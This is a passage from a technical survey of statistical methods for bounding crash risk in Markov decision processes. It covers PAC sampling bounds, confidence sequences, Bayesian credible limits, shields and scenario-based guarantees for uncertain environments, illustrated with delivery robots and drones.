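This covers only one transition. With p_min = 0.01, an action can have up to 100 next states, and a model may have 1,000 state-action pairs. To be 95% confident that no transition is missing anywhere, the engineer has to divide δ by 100,000 and sample every pair 1,444 times. The number of samples also grows in proportion to 1/p_min. For p_min = 0.0001, ruling out a single missing transition takes about 30,000 samples.

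Kueffner and colleagues describe another way to use p_min. The program uses part of δ to compute lower bounds on the probabilities of the transitions it has seen from a state. Once these bounds sum to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too little for another transition.

A value for p_min has to come from outside the data. Scientists often know limits on the rates of chemical reactions. But an engineer may know that an unreliable component can fail without knowing how small the probability of failure could be. In that case, it is more realistic to assume that the support is known than to assume a value for p_min.

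### Which requirements a program can learn

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, without further knowledge of the environment, PAC learning for an LTL requirement is possible from a reasonable number of samples only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets the requirement. This condition holds for "do not reach the pit within 100 steps" but not for "never reach the pit".

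The proof compares two models. In both, a robot at a junction has two actions. Each moves the robot with probability p, one to a garage and the other to a pit, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The models differ only in which action leads to the pit. Always taking the right action gives a risk of 0, and always taking the wrong one gives a risk of 1. Until the robot first leaves the junction, its data are the same in both models, so there is no way to tell from them which action is right. An algorithm therefore needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown, no number of samples chosen in advance is always enough.

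A deadline of 100 steps removes this problem. If p is one in a million, even the wrong action leads to the pit before the deadline with a probability of only about 0.0001.

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues doesn't contradict this theorem, because it uses p_min and, if stopped early, returns whatever gap it has reached, which may be 1. Other learning methods replace the LTL formula with a proxy that has extra settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the proxy's best policy becomes best for the original formula only in a limit that the settings can't reach.

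Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use one more piece of knowledge, the ε-recurrence time T. Every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a group at least twice. From then on, such a run only revisits states it has already seen. If the engineer knows T, the required number of samples is polynomial in T, the size of the model, 1/ε and 1/δ.

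A polynomial number of samples can still be very large. One of their tests has 12 states, four actions, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and T = 19. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of every state-action pair, and guarantees only that the policy's probability of success is within 6ε, or 0.30, of the best. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the formula probably requires far more data than necessary. They can also derive a limit on T from p_min, but for 12 states and p_min = 0.2, that limit is about 20 billion steps.

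### Using the same confidence level at every check

The program checks its intervals repeatedly and decides from the data when to stop. An interval that has 95% confidence after a fixed number of samples may have less when the program stops this way. Kueffner and colleagues reviewed seven earlier methods and found that all except the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues use the full δ at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

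Their example has a single uncertain step, which leads to the target state with probability p and otherwise to a state from which the run can't continue. If the target is a crash, the risk is p. Suppose p is 0.05, and an engineer keeps recording attempts until the 95% upper Clopper–Pearson limit falls below 0.05. This happens after 59 attempts if none of them crashes, which has a probability of 4.8%. Otherwise the engineer continues, and can stop at 93 attempts with one crash, at 124 with two or at 153 with three. By then, the probability that the engineer has stopped with a false bound is 10.6%, and it is 100% if the engineer never gives up.

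The last figure follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. As the number of samples n grows, the typical distance between the observed frequency and the true probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the width of an ordinary confidence interval. But the frequency occasionally deviates more than usual, and by this law the largest deviations are about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors. This number grows without limit, so any interval with a fixed number of standard errors will eventually miss the true probability.

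It grows extremely slowly, though, from 2.3 for a million samples to only 3.3 for 10¹⁰⁰. Hoeffding's intervals are so wide that Kueffner and colleagues could not find an existing program using them that reliably gave wrong answers. A 2010 analysis had already shown that stopping at a given width can break the guarantee with Clopper–Pearson intervals. These intervals are narrower when crashes are rare in the data, so the program tends to stop after a lucky run.

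Kueffner and colleagues include the algorithm of Perez and colleagues among the six, but the objection about repeated checks doesn't seem to apply to it. The algorithm fixes the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance and ignores any further samples.

### Spending δ on a schedule

The simplest fix is to divide δ among the checks. Ashok and colleagues give the first check δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on. These shares sum to at most δ however many checks there are, so by the union bound, the probability that every check is correct is at least 1 − δ.

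If the program checks after every 100 samples and halves δ each time, the smaller δ widens the intervals as fast as the new data narrow them, so Hoeffding's margin never falls below 0.059. The program can avoid this by doubling the number of samples between checks each time, but it may then collect many more samples than it needs before the next check.

It can also reduce each check's share of δ more slowly. If check i gets 6δ/(π²i²), the shares still sum to δ, and the tenth check gets 0.0061δ instead of 0.00098δ. The margin then shrinks to zero even with evenly spaced checks. But the union bound still treats every check as a separate experiment, although the tenth check uses mostly the same data as the ninth.

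### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval Cₜ for every number of samples t, such that

Pr[p lies in Cₜ for every t] ≥ 1 − δ

The program can therefore check after every sample and stop for any reason.

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the crash probability is q. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Before each attempt, the gambler predicts a crash probability u from the earlier data. If the robot crashes, the stake is multiplied by u/q, and otherwise by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the expected multiplier is

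q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1

so the gambler can't expect to win, whatever the predictions. Ville's inequality states that the probability of such a stake ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. If the stake exceeds 20, the program can therefore reject q with 95% confidence. The confidence sequence consists of all values of q that the program has not rejected.

The engineer from the earlier example could use this method with a standard prediction rule that starts at 0.5 and adjusts after each attempt. The upper limit then falls below 0.05 after 158 attempts without a crash, instead of 59. In return, if p is 0.05, the probability that the limit ever falls below 0.05 is at most 5%, no matter how many attempts the engineer makes.

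Kueffner and colleagues also apply the test to the value that robust value iteration needs, using the set for the whole next-state distribution mentioned earlier. For an upper bound on the risk, nature's worst distribution in this set gives each next state s′ a probability proportional to

(number of times s′ occurred) / (η − x(s′))

where x(s′) is the current value of s′, and the number η is larger than all these values. This raises the probabilities of dangerous next states. A smaller η shifts more probability to them, and the program searches for the η at which the distribution is just on the edge of rejection. A next state that has never occurred needs separate treatment.

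Because the bounds hold after every sample, the program can update the values during a run and use them to choose the next action, rather than sampling and solving in separate phases.

### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models with 62 to 345,120 states, mostly at 90% confidence. They ran each method ten times on each model, with a two-minute limit per run, and counted the samples the method needed to reach a given precision. They divided this count by the best method's count on the same model and took the geometric mean over all models. A run that reached the time limit counted as twice the worst method's result.

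| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| Test on the value itself | 1.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson with a schedule, solving while sampling | 1.6 |
| Clopper–Pearson with a schedule, separate phases | 5.9 |
| Ashok and colleagues, corrected | 50 |

The 50-fold saving that Kueffner and colleagues report is relative to the best method on each model. Compared with the value test alone, the saving is 50/1.3, or about 38-fold. Much of this saving doesn't depend on confidence sequences. A better schedule and Clopper–Pearson intervals reduce the score from 50 to 5.9 even when sampling and solving are separate phases, and solving while sampling reduces it further.

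The savings also vary between models. For a network protocol with 1,038 states, the value test needed about 21,300 samples and the corrected 2019 method about 389,700. For another model with only 613 states, the value test needed about 317,000 samples to reduce the gap to 0.2, and the 2019 method about 10 million.

### Crashes during sampling

All these methods visit unsafe states while they collect data. If one sample in 1,000 ended in a crash, 317,000 samples would include about 317 crashes. Choosing promising actions doesn't prevent this, because an untried action has a lower bound of zero on its risk and therefore looks promising. The program also has to return the system to its initial state after every run.

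These methods therefore need a simulator, or a system whose failures do little harm and can be reversed. With a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, and the engineer still has to show how close they are to the real ones.

A shield, by contrast, protects the system during operation, whatever policy the agent follows, but it needs a model before the agent starts. A classical shield blocks every action after which the agent can no longer guarantee that it will avoid unsafe states. To do this, the shield only needs to know which transitions have nonzero probability. But if every action carries some small risk, it may block them all.

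Shields that allow some risk usually need the transition probabilities, which the sampling was supposed to estimate. They may also fail to limit the total risk, as the earlier example of a repeated risky action showed. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the risk and leave every safe policy unrestricted.

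The proof amounts to this example. A robot arrives at one of two junctions, each with probability 0.5. Each junction has a safe action and a dangerous one that always ends in a crash, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action at only one junction is within the limit. But a shield at one junction has no information about what the policy would have done at the other. If the shield allows the dangerous action at both junctions, a policy that always takes it crashes with probability 1. If the shield blocks the dangerous action at either junction, it interferes with a policy that takes it only there and is therefore within the limit.

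Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that guarantee the limit but block some safe policies. One assumes the worst about what the policy would do elsewhere, and in their tests it allowed only the same actions as a classical shield. Another starts cautious and then permits more behaviour based on recorded runs, while keeping the total risk within the limit. All these guarantees assume the shield's model is correct.

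An engineer could build a cautious shield from worst-case probabilities estimated from an existing log, then collect more data while using it. The new data would narrow the intervals for the permitted actions, so the shield could allow more actions. But an action that the shield always blocks produces no new data, so the engineer would need a simulator or another source of evidence to find out whether it is safe.

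## Bayesian posteriors compared with confidence sets

All the confidence sets so far use only transition counts. Bayesian methods also use a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the counts to give a posterior distribution.

### Updating with counts

The usual prior for the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a crash, is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After k crashes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so updating adds the numbers of crashes and crash-free trials to the two parameters. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every crash probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

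The Dirichlet distribution extends this to several next states, with one parameter for each. If an engineer starts with a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior for the delivery robot, the earlier counts of 10 crashes, 190 finished deliveries and 800 steps where the robot kept driving give a Dirichlet(11, 191, 801) posterior. The posterior mean of the crash probability is 11/1003, or about 0.011. Each draw from the posterior is a complete transition model, so a program can draw thousands of models, solve each one and see how much the risk varies.

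### What each statement asserts

A 95% upper confidence limit falls below the true probability in at most 5% of data sets, whatever that probability is. The true probability lies below a 95% upper credible limit with posterior probability 95%, given the prior and the observed data. As Petrik and Russell (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, frequentists treat the transition probabilities as fixed and the data as random, while Bayesians do the reverse.

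The credible statement gives a probability that this particular bound is right, which the confidence statement does not, but only the confidence statement holds for every possible value of the crash probability. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) lists reading a confidence interval as a credible interval as one of the six mistakes, and adds that credible intervals in general don't contain the true value in the stated share of repeated experiments.

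### No crashes in 1,000 trials

Suppose an engineer starts from a uniform prior on the crash probability p, and the system then completes 1,000 trials without a crash. The posterior for p is Beta(1, 1001). The engineer wants to know the probability of at least one crash in the next 1,000 trials, which would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ if p were known.

- Averaging this risk over the posterior gives 1 − 1001/2001, or 0.50.
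- Plugging in the posterior mean, p = 1/1002, gives 0.63.
- Plugging in the 95% upper credible limit, p = 0.0030, gives 0.95.

Under this posterior, the risk over the next 1,000 trials is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.50 and its 95th percentile is 0.95. Computing the risk from the mean of p gives a higher number than this average because large values of p raise the mean of p more than they raise the risk. For example, doubling p from 0.003 to 0.006 raises the risk only from 0.95 to 0.998.

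The figure of 0.50 gives the betting odds on a crash for someone who accepts the prior. It combines chance with ignorance about p and doesn't show how much comes from each. If an operator runs 100 identical robots for 1,000 trials each, an average of 50 will crash, but because the robots all share the same p, any number from 0 to 100 is about equally likely.

The figure of 0.63 would be right if each of the 1,000 trials used a different system, with its own crash probability drawn from the posterior. It is too high for a single system with a fixed p. The figure of 0.95 is a safety bound λ with δ = 0.05, because the posterior probability that the risk is at most 0.95 is 95%.

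### From a posterior to a guarantee

The simplest way to get a bound for a whole model is to build a credible set for each state and action and solve the resulting robust MDP. As with confidence sets, the bound holds whenever the sets contain the true model, but the probability that they do is now a posterior probability. For the delivery robot, splitting δ = 0.05 among three credible intervals gives λ of about 0.11, almost the same as with the Clopper–Pearson intervals.

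The engineer can also use the posterior of the risk itself. The robot's risk of ever crashing is p/(p + q), which has the distribution Beta(11, 191) under the Dirichlet(11, 191, 801) posterior. Its 95% quantile is 0.083. This bound is tighter than 0.11 because it doesn't split δ or assume that the crash and finishing probabilities are both at their worst.

For a fixed policy, a program can estimate such a quantile by solving many sampled models. Delage and Mannor studied the harder problem of choosing the policy with the best quantile in 2010. In terms of safety, they look for the policy π with the smallest y such that

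Pr over P from the posterior [unsafe-outcome probability of π in P ≤ y] ≥ 1 − δ

This problem is NP-hard in general. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor also gave an approximation whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations of the least-observed action. The approximate problem is still non-convex, though standard optimisation methods often find useful solutions.

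Bayes-adaptive planning accounts for what the agent will learn while it acts. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes a model whose state includes the history so far and whose transitions also update the posterior. The result is an ordinary MDP with known probabilities, but *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that its state space is exponentially larger than the original's.

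A policy that minimises average risk in this enlarged MDP may be a poor choice for someone who wants a guarantee. Suppose the main road has a known crash probability of 0.0009 per trip. The side street has had 998 trips without a crash, so with a uniform prior its posterior mean is 0.001. For a single trip, the main road has the lower average risk. Over 1,000 trips, the average risk of a crash is 0.59 on the main road and 0.50 on the side street, because the side street's unknown crash probability is the same on every trip and may be very low. But the 95% quantile of the risk is 0.95 on the side street and 0.59 on the main road, so an agent that minimises this quantile takes the main road.

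*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the average over the worst share of outcomes instead, which makes the agent averse to both chance and ignorance. This doesn't help if the only outcomes are "crash" and "no crash". If the average crash risk is 0.02, for example, crashes make up 40% of the worst 5% of runs, however the risk divides between chance and ignorance.

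### Smaller Bayesian sets

A credible set protects against errors in every direction, including many that don't affect the risk. In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) give an example with three next states and the posterior Dirichlet(10, 10, 1). If the third state is a crash, the L1 ball they construct at the 80% level allows a crash probability of 0.18, even though the crash probability is below 0.08 with 80% posterior probability. They also show that credible sets can grow considerably with the number of states.

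Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, builds smaller sets that need not contain the true model with high probability. If x(s′) is the risk computed for next state s′, the set for each state and action only has to contain one distribution whose average risk, Σ P(s′) · x(s′), is at least the posterior quantile of that average at level 1 − δ/m, where m is the number of state-action pairs. The worst-case average over the set is then at least that high.

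The values x and the sets depend on each other, so RSVF starts with a guess for x, builds the smallest L1 balls that work for it, and solves the robust MDP. If the balls also work for the new values, it stops. Otherwise, it adds these values to its list, builds balls that work for every entry, and repeats. Petrik and Russell proved that if the method stops, its bound on the chosen policy's performance holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The method may never stop, in which case the engineer can fall back on ordinary credible sets.

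This shortcut relies on the Bayesian form of the guarantee. Given the data, the computed values x are fixed numbers, so a bound for those values is enough. A frequentist guarantee is over repeated data sets, where x varies along with the sampling errors, so the proof usually has to cover every x the procedure might produce.

Petrik and Russell tested RSVF at the 95% confidence level on a single step with five possible next states, using 200 simulated data sets for each sample size. Bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible sets were never wrong, while RSVF's were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim, credible sets were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was much better. RSVF's bounds were never wrong there, so they were still more cautious than necessary. An earlier version of the paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018),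 attributed this partly to the union bound and rectangularity. The single-step tests drew the true probabilities from the same prior that RSVF used, so these tests don't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

Lobo and colleagues later dropped the sets. At each state, their version of value iteration replaces the worst case over a set with a posterior quantile of the expected value of the next state, estimated from samples. They proved that this gives a tighter bound than credible sets do, and the method produced less conservative policies in three test domains.

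*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2019) compared Bayesian and frequentist sets on the same five problems at the 95% level. The table shows how far the guaranteed return fell below the return predicted by the average model, as a fraction of that prediction. Both columns use L1 balls with optimised weights.

| Problem | Bayesian | Frequentist |
|---|---|---|
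| RiverSwim | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 1.84 | 5.55 |
| Inventory management | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian guarantees are tighter on every problem, probably in part because the frequentist sets rely on loose Hoeffding-type inequalities, and not only because of the prior. For the delivery robot, replacing Hoeffding with Clopper–Pearson removed nearly all of the difference between the frequentist set and a credible set with a uniform prior.

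### How much the prior matters

After 1,000 trials without a crash, the answer depends heavily on the prior. The table compares four priors for the same data.

| Prior | Average risk, next 1,000 trials | 95% limit on p | 95% limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.0030 | 0.95 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.29 | 0.0019 | 0.85 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 0.083 | 0.00027 | 0.24 |
| Half on p = 0, half uniform | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |

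The Jeffreys prior is a common default. Beta(1, 10,000) is equivalent to a uniform prior followed by 9,999 trials without a crash. The last prior describes an engineer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that crashes are impossible and a 50% chance that p could be anything. After the 1,000 trials, this engineer is 99.9% sure that crashes are impossible.

These limits can also fail as confidence limits. *Statistical techniques to estimate the SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rate* (2020) cites the Jeffreys interval as a Bayesian interval with strong coverage, meaning it contains the true value in close to the stated share of data sets. But if p is 0.002, 1,000 trials contain no crash with probability 13.5%, and the 95% Jeffreys limit is then 0.0019, which is too low. With a Beta(1, 10,000) prior and a true p of 0.001, the limit is too low in more than 99.9% of data sets, because 1,000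 trials rarely contain enough crashes to outweigh the prior.

### Sets of priors

If an engineer can't justify a single prior, one option is to use a whole set of priors and report the range of results. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, do this for each transition. The engineer gives a prior interval from l to u, and a range from n₁ to n₂ for how many samples the prior is worth. If the observed frequencies agree with the prior intervals, then after k occurrences in N samples the new interval is

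(n₂ · l + k)/(n₂ + N) to (n₂ · u + k)/(n₂ + N)

If any next state's frequency is above its upper limit, the upper limits use the smaller number n₁ instead, which gives the data more weight. The lower limits also use n₁ if any frequency is below its lower limit. Suppose the prior interval for crashing is 0.01 to 0.02, worth 500 to 1,000 samples, and 10 of the next 100 steps end in a crash. If all the other frequencies lie within their intervals, the interval for crashing becomes 0.018 to 0.033. It moves up and widens because the data conflict with the prior.

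The program can compute a robust policy from the current intervals at any time. For systems that change, Suilen and colleagues cap n₁ and n₂ to limit how far old data can outweigh new data. In one test, the agent had to reach the end of a chain of 30 states, and the probabilities of its actions were swapped after 100 to 100,000 runs. Their method was the only one tested that found the best policy both before and after the change. A lower cap made it adapt faster but converge more slowly when nothing changed. In tests without changes, it was the first to find a best policy in every environment, and its predictions of the policy's performance were usually, but not always, conservative.

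The method requires the engineer to know the support, and its intervals have no PAC guarantee. Their width shrinks as 1/N, but the typical sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough data the intervals become too narrow. With the experiments' default prior and a true probability of 0.5, an interval computed from one batch of 10,000 samples misses the true value about 93% of the time. Suilen and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee only for an alternative that uses Hoeffding's inequality. Their printed formula for it divides the interval width among the transitions, but a valid proof has to divide the permitted error probability.

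*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses sets of priors for failures that have never occurred. Its models run in continuous time, so the paper estimates failure rates instead of probabilities per step. The engineer only has to make a few statements such as "I am 30% sure that the rate is at most 0.0002". Infinitely many priors fit such statements, and the paper derives the lowest and highest posterior means that these priors can produce.

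As time passes without a failure, the upper end of this range falls and then levels off. For the example above, the simplified formula levels off at 0.0002/0.3, or about 0.00067. Solving the full optimisation problem would bring this down to 0.0002 but no lower, because the engineer's statement also fits a prior with no probability below 0.0002. Further failure-free operation then can't improve the bound, so the engineer needs a more detailed prior. The range covers only posterior means, so its upper end is not a 95% limit on the true rate.

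For regular events, such as failed cleaning attempts, they use an update with the same structure as Suilen and colleagues' update. They tested both methods in a simulated mission in which an underwater robot inspected six mooring chains at an offshore wind farm and cleaned them where necessary. The probability of mission failure had to stay below 5%, and the robot had limited energy. Before each cleaning attempt, a program updated the rates and checked the remaining plans. At the third chain, eight plans were feasible before the first attempt, seven after one failed attempt and five after two. The third attempt succeeded. The plans that became infeasible needed too much energy, so the mission did little to test the bound on catastrophic damage.

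### Coverage or conditioning

Frequentists object that a credible limit on a rare failure may mostly reflect the prior. A manufacturer and a regulator with different priors can get limits of 0.00027 and 0.0030 from the same 1,000 trials. A confidence limit doesn't require them to agree on a prior, although they still have to agree that the trials are independent and representative.

Bayesians reply that ignoring prior knowledge wastes data. If an earlier version of the robot completed 9,999 trials without a crash, that record is relevant to the new version even if the two aren't identical. A frequentist can pool the records by assuming that both versions have the same crash probability, or leave the old ones out. A prior also allows something in between, such as counting each old trial as a tenth of a new one. But the engineer then has to defend that weight, and the trials alone may not be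 enough to check it.

The other Bayesian argument is that an engineer has one data set and wants to draw a conclusion from it. *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2016) recommends credible intervals for this reason. In an extreme case, the method for learning shared parameters produces an empty confidence region, which cannot contain the true parameters, whatever its stated confidence. *Coherent frequentism* (2009) describes the general problem as one of "recognizable subsets", identifiable kinds of data sets for which the stated confidence is misleading. *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (Lee, 2026) argues that frequentist theory allows more probability statements after the data are in than its usual slogan suggests.

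Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about whether a bound must account for the stopping rule. In the earlier example, an engineer who kept sampling until the 95% Clopper–Pearson limit fell below 0.05 was certain to get a false bound if p was 0.05. The same is true of a credible limit with a uniform prior, but a Bayesian makes no correction because the posterior depends only on the trial outcomes, not on why the trials ended. If crash probabilities varied between systems as the prior describes, at most 5% of the engineers who stopped with such a limit would be wrong. This guarantee is an average over systems, whereas a frequentist guarantee must hold even for the least favourable system.

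Russel, Gu and Petrik (2019), in *Robust Exploration with Tight Bayesian Plausibility Sets*, call the two kinds of guarantee qualitatively different and difficult to compare. A confidence limit is easier to defend in a safety case that has to convince people with different priors. A credible limit is more useful when there is relevant earlier evidence and the people relying on the bound accept how the prior uses it. The engineer should say which kind of limit is being reported, and report a credible limit together with its prior and the results under a few other priors.

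### When the two approaches agree

With a uniform prior, the upper credible limit for a single probability is almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson limit. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the only difference is that the exponent in the equation for u is 1,001 instead of 1,000, so the uniform prior counts as one extra safe trial. Such agreement led the physicist Edwin Jaynes, quoted in *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state*, to accept confidence intervals only where they match Bayesian ones.

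The approaches also agree if the prior matches the actual frequencies in a population of systems and the confidence level is an average over that population. With enough data, most priors lead to nearly the same posterior. Lobo and colleagues use the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that under mild conditions the posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior.

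For rare failures, safe trials alone don't remove the influence of the prior; the data must include enough failures. With 10 crashes in 1,000 trials, the 95% limits under the uniform and Jeffreys priors are 0.0169 and 0.0163, a difference of about 4%. With no crashes, the uniform limit is about 56% higher than the Jeffreys limit, whether after 1,000 trials or a million.

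## Guarantees for environments drawn from a population

The methods so far assume one true transition model. For example, the shared parameters that Schnitzer and colleagues learn have a single true value, and more data narrow the region around it. But a delivery drone flies in different weather every day. Its crash probability may be 0.01 on a calm day and 0.30 in a storm, and data from calm days can't be used to estimate how often storms occur. The engineer wants to know how likely the drone is to satisfy its safety bound on the next day.

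The usual model for environments drawn from a population is an uncertain parametric MDP, which is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution over its parameters. Each deployment draws new parameter values, which stay fixed for the whole run. The distribution can take any form. In an example from *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025), two parameters both equal 0.5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise vary uniformly within fixed ranges. The distribution describes how often each environment occurs, unlike a Bayesian posterior, which describes what an engineer believes about one system. The engineer doesn't have to know the distribution but must be able to draw from it, for instance by picking days from weather records.

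### Three numbers instead of two

A guarantee for a population needs a third number, ε, in addition to λ and δ:

Pr over the sampled environments [at least a share 1 − ε of all environments have an unsafe-outcome probability of at most λ] ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose λ is 0.05, ε is 0.03 and δ is 0.05. Then, with 95% confidence, the risk that a flight ends in a crash is at most 5% on at least 97% of days. On the remaining days, up to about 11 a year, the guarantee sets no limit on the risk. The confidence is below 100% because the sampled days may have been unusually calm.

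If λ is fixed in advance, the engineer can find ε by counting. If a share s of the population satisfies the bound, 100 independently drawn environments all satisfy it with probability s¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when s = 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.970. So if all 100 satisfy the bound, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at least about 97% of the population does. The same calculation applied earlier to trials without a crash. If two of the 100 environments violate the bound, the Clopper–Pearson limit gives a share of at least 93.8%.

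### The scenario approach

Often the engineer has no particular λ in mind and wants the lowest one that the sample supports. The scenario approach, a method from optimisation, handles this case:

1. Draw N environments, called scenarios, independently from the population.
2. Compute the unsafe-outcome probability in each.
3. Let λ be the highest of these probabilities.
4. Compute ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

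Choosing λ after seeing the sample does not weaken the guarantee here. If more than a share ε of the population has a risk above λ, then none of the N sampled environments was among the most dangerous ones, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ.

In general, the approach replaces a condition on infinitely many environments with one condition for each sampled environment. The standard theory requires these conditions to be convex in the quantity being optimised. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) relies on the same requirement when it applies the approach to samples of continuous noise. Here only λ is optimised, and each condition requires λ to be at least the risk in one environment, so the conditions are always convex.

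Covering 99% of environments with 95% confidence takes 299 samples, and covering 99.9% with the same confidence takes 2,995. Raising the confidence requires fewer extra samples. Covering 99% of environments with 99.99% confidence takes 917 samples, about three times as many as with 95% confidence.

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, applied this to a drone that carries a load through a valley with obstacles. The model had about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters for the weather. On each day, the drone had to be able to reach its target safely with probability at least 0.9. They drew 5,000 weather conditions and solved an ordinary MDP for each, which took 9.5 minutes in total. With 99.99% confidence, the drone could meet the requirement on at least 90.6% of days. A separate upper bound, at the same confidence, was 94.6%.

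The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of states or parameters, because each environment contributes only one number. Parameter lifting can handle far fewer parameters than the scenario approach, but it covers every value in a range, including the rare storm in which no policy is safe. The scenario approach may leave that storm out.

For a λ fixed in advance, Badings and colleagues use a more cautious formula than the simple count, dividing δ by N to allow for every possible number of violations. If all 100 sampled environments satisfy the bound, their formula guarantees a share of 0.927 at 95% confidence, instead of 0.970. With 20 violations in 100, it guarantees 0.654 at 90% confidence, compared with about 0.74 from the Clopper–Pearson limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit is also valid here, because each environment is an independent trial with the same probability of a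 violation.

### Policies that see the weather and policies that don't

The 90.6% figure for the drone applies when the operator observes the weather each morning and computes a policy for it. The guarantee is that a good policy exists on most days, but it may be a different policy each day.

Suppose a drone can fly left or right around a tower. The wind makes the left side dangerous on half of all days and the right side dangerous on the other half. The crash probability is 0.5 on the dangerous side and 0.01 on the safe side. A drone that observes the wind and picks the safe side meets the threshold λ = 0.01 every day, while one that always flies on the same side meets it on only half of all days.

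In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) measured this difference on a drone model with 200 sampled environments and 99.999% confidence. They also used two methods to look for a single policy for all environments. One improves the policy step by step in whichever sampled environment is currently the worst. The other builds an interval MDP from the lowest and highest value of each transition probability in the sample. The table shows their success probabilities converted to failure probabilities.

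| Policy | λ | Guaranteed limit on the share above λ | Observed share above λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per environment, parameters seen | 0.699 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| One per environment, parameters not seen | 0.699 | None | 0.749 |
| Single policy, stepwise improvement | 0.805 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
| Single policy, interval MDP | 0.935 | 1 | 0.015 |

The second row shows the results for a policy computed for one random environment and tested in another. The policy exceeded λ about three quarters of the time, although the limit for known parameters was 5.6%. The interval MDP gives the highest λ because it lets the wind push the drone left in one place and right in another, which rarely happens on the same day.

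The guaranteed limit for the single policy rises from 0.056 to 0.245 because the program used the same environments to choose the policy and then to compute the guarantee. A policy chosen this way can fit the sampled environments better than new ones. Rickard and colleagues account for this by counting the sampled environments whose removal would change the solution. The guarantee weakens as this count grows.

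Alternatively, the engineer can choose the policy using 100 environments and test it on the other 100. The policy is then fixed before the test, so the simple formula applies and gives a limit of 0.109 at the same confidence. But the program has only half as many environments for choosing the policy.

### When the sampled environments are also uncertain

These calculations assume that the engineer knows the exact transition probabilities in every sampled environment. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) drops this assumption. In its setting, the engineer can only record runs in each environment, for example by flying the drone on different days.

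The method chooses a policy on one half of the environments and tests it on the other half. For each test environment, it builds an interval MDP from the recorded runs and computes the policy's worst-case risk. The highest of these values is λ. The guarantee can now fail because the sampled environments are unrepresentative or because the bound for an individual environment is too low.

With 300 exactly known environments and 99% confidence, ε would be 0.015. Now suppose that each of the 300 bounds is wrong with probability at most 0.0001. The probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 3%, which is already more than the permitted δ of 1%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow up to j wrong bounds. They don't know which ones are wrong, so they calculate ε as if j environments had exceeded λ:

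Σ (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ − Pr[more than j of the N bounds are wrong]

where the sum runs from i = 0 to j. For j = 1, the probability of two or more wrong bounds is about 0.0004. This leaves 0.0096 of δ for the sampling of environments, and ε is about 0.022. The paper reports a slightly more cautious 0.027.

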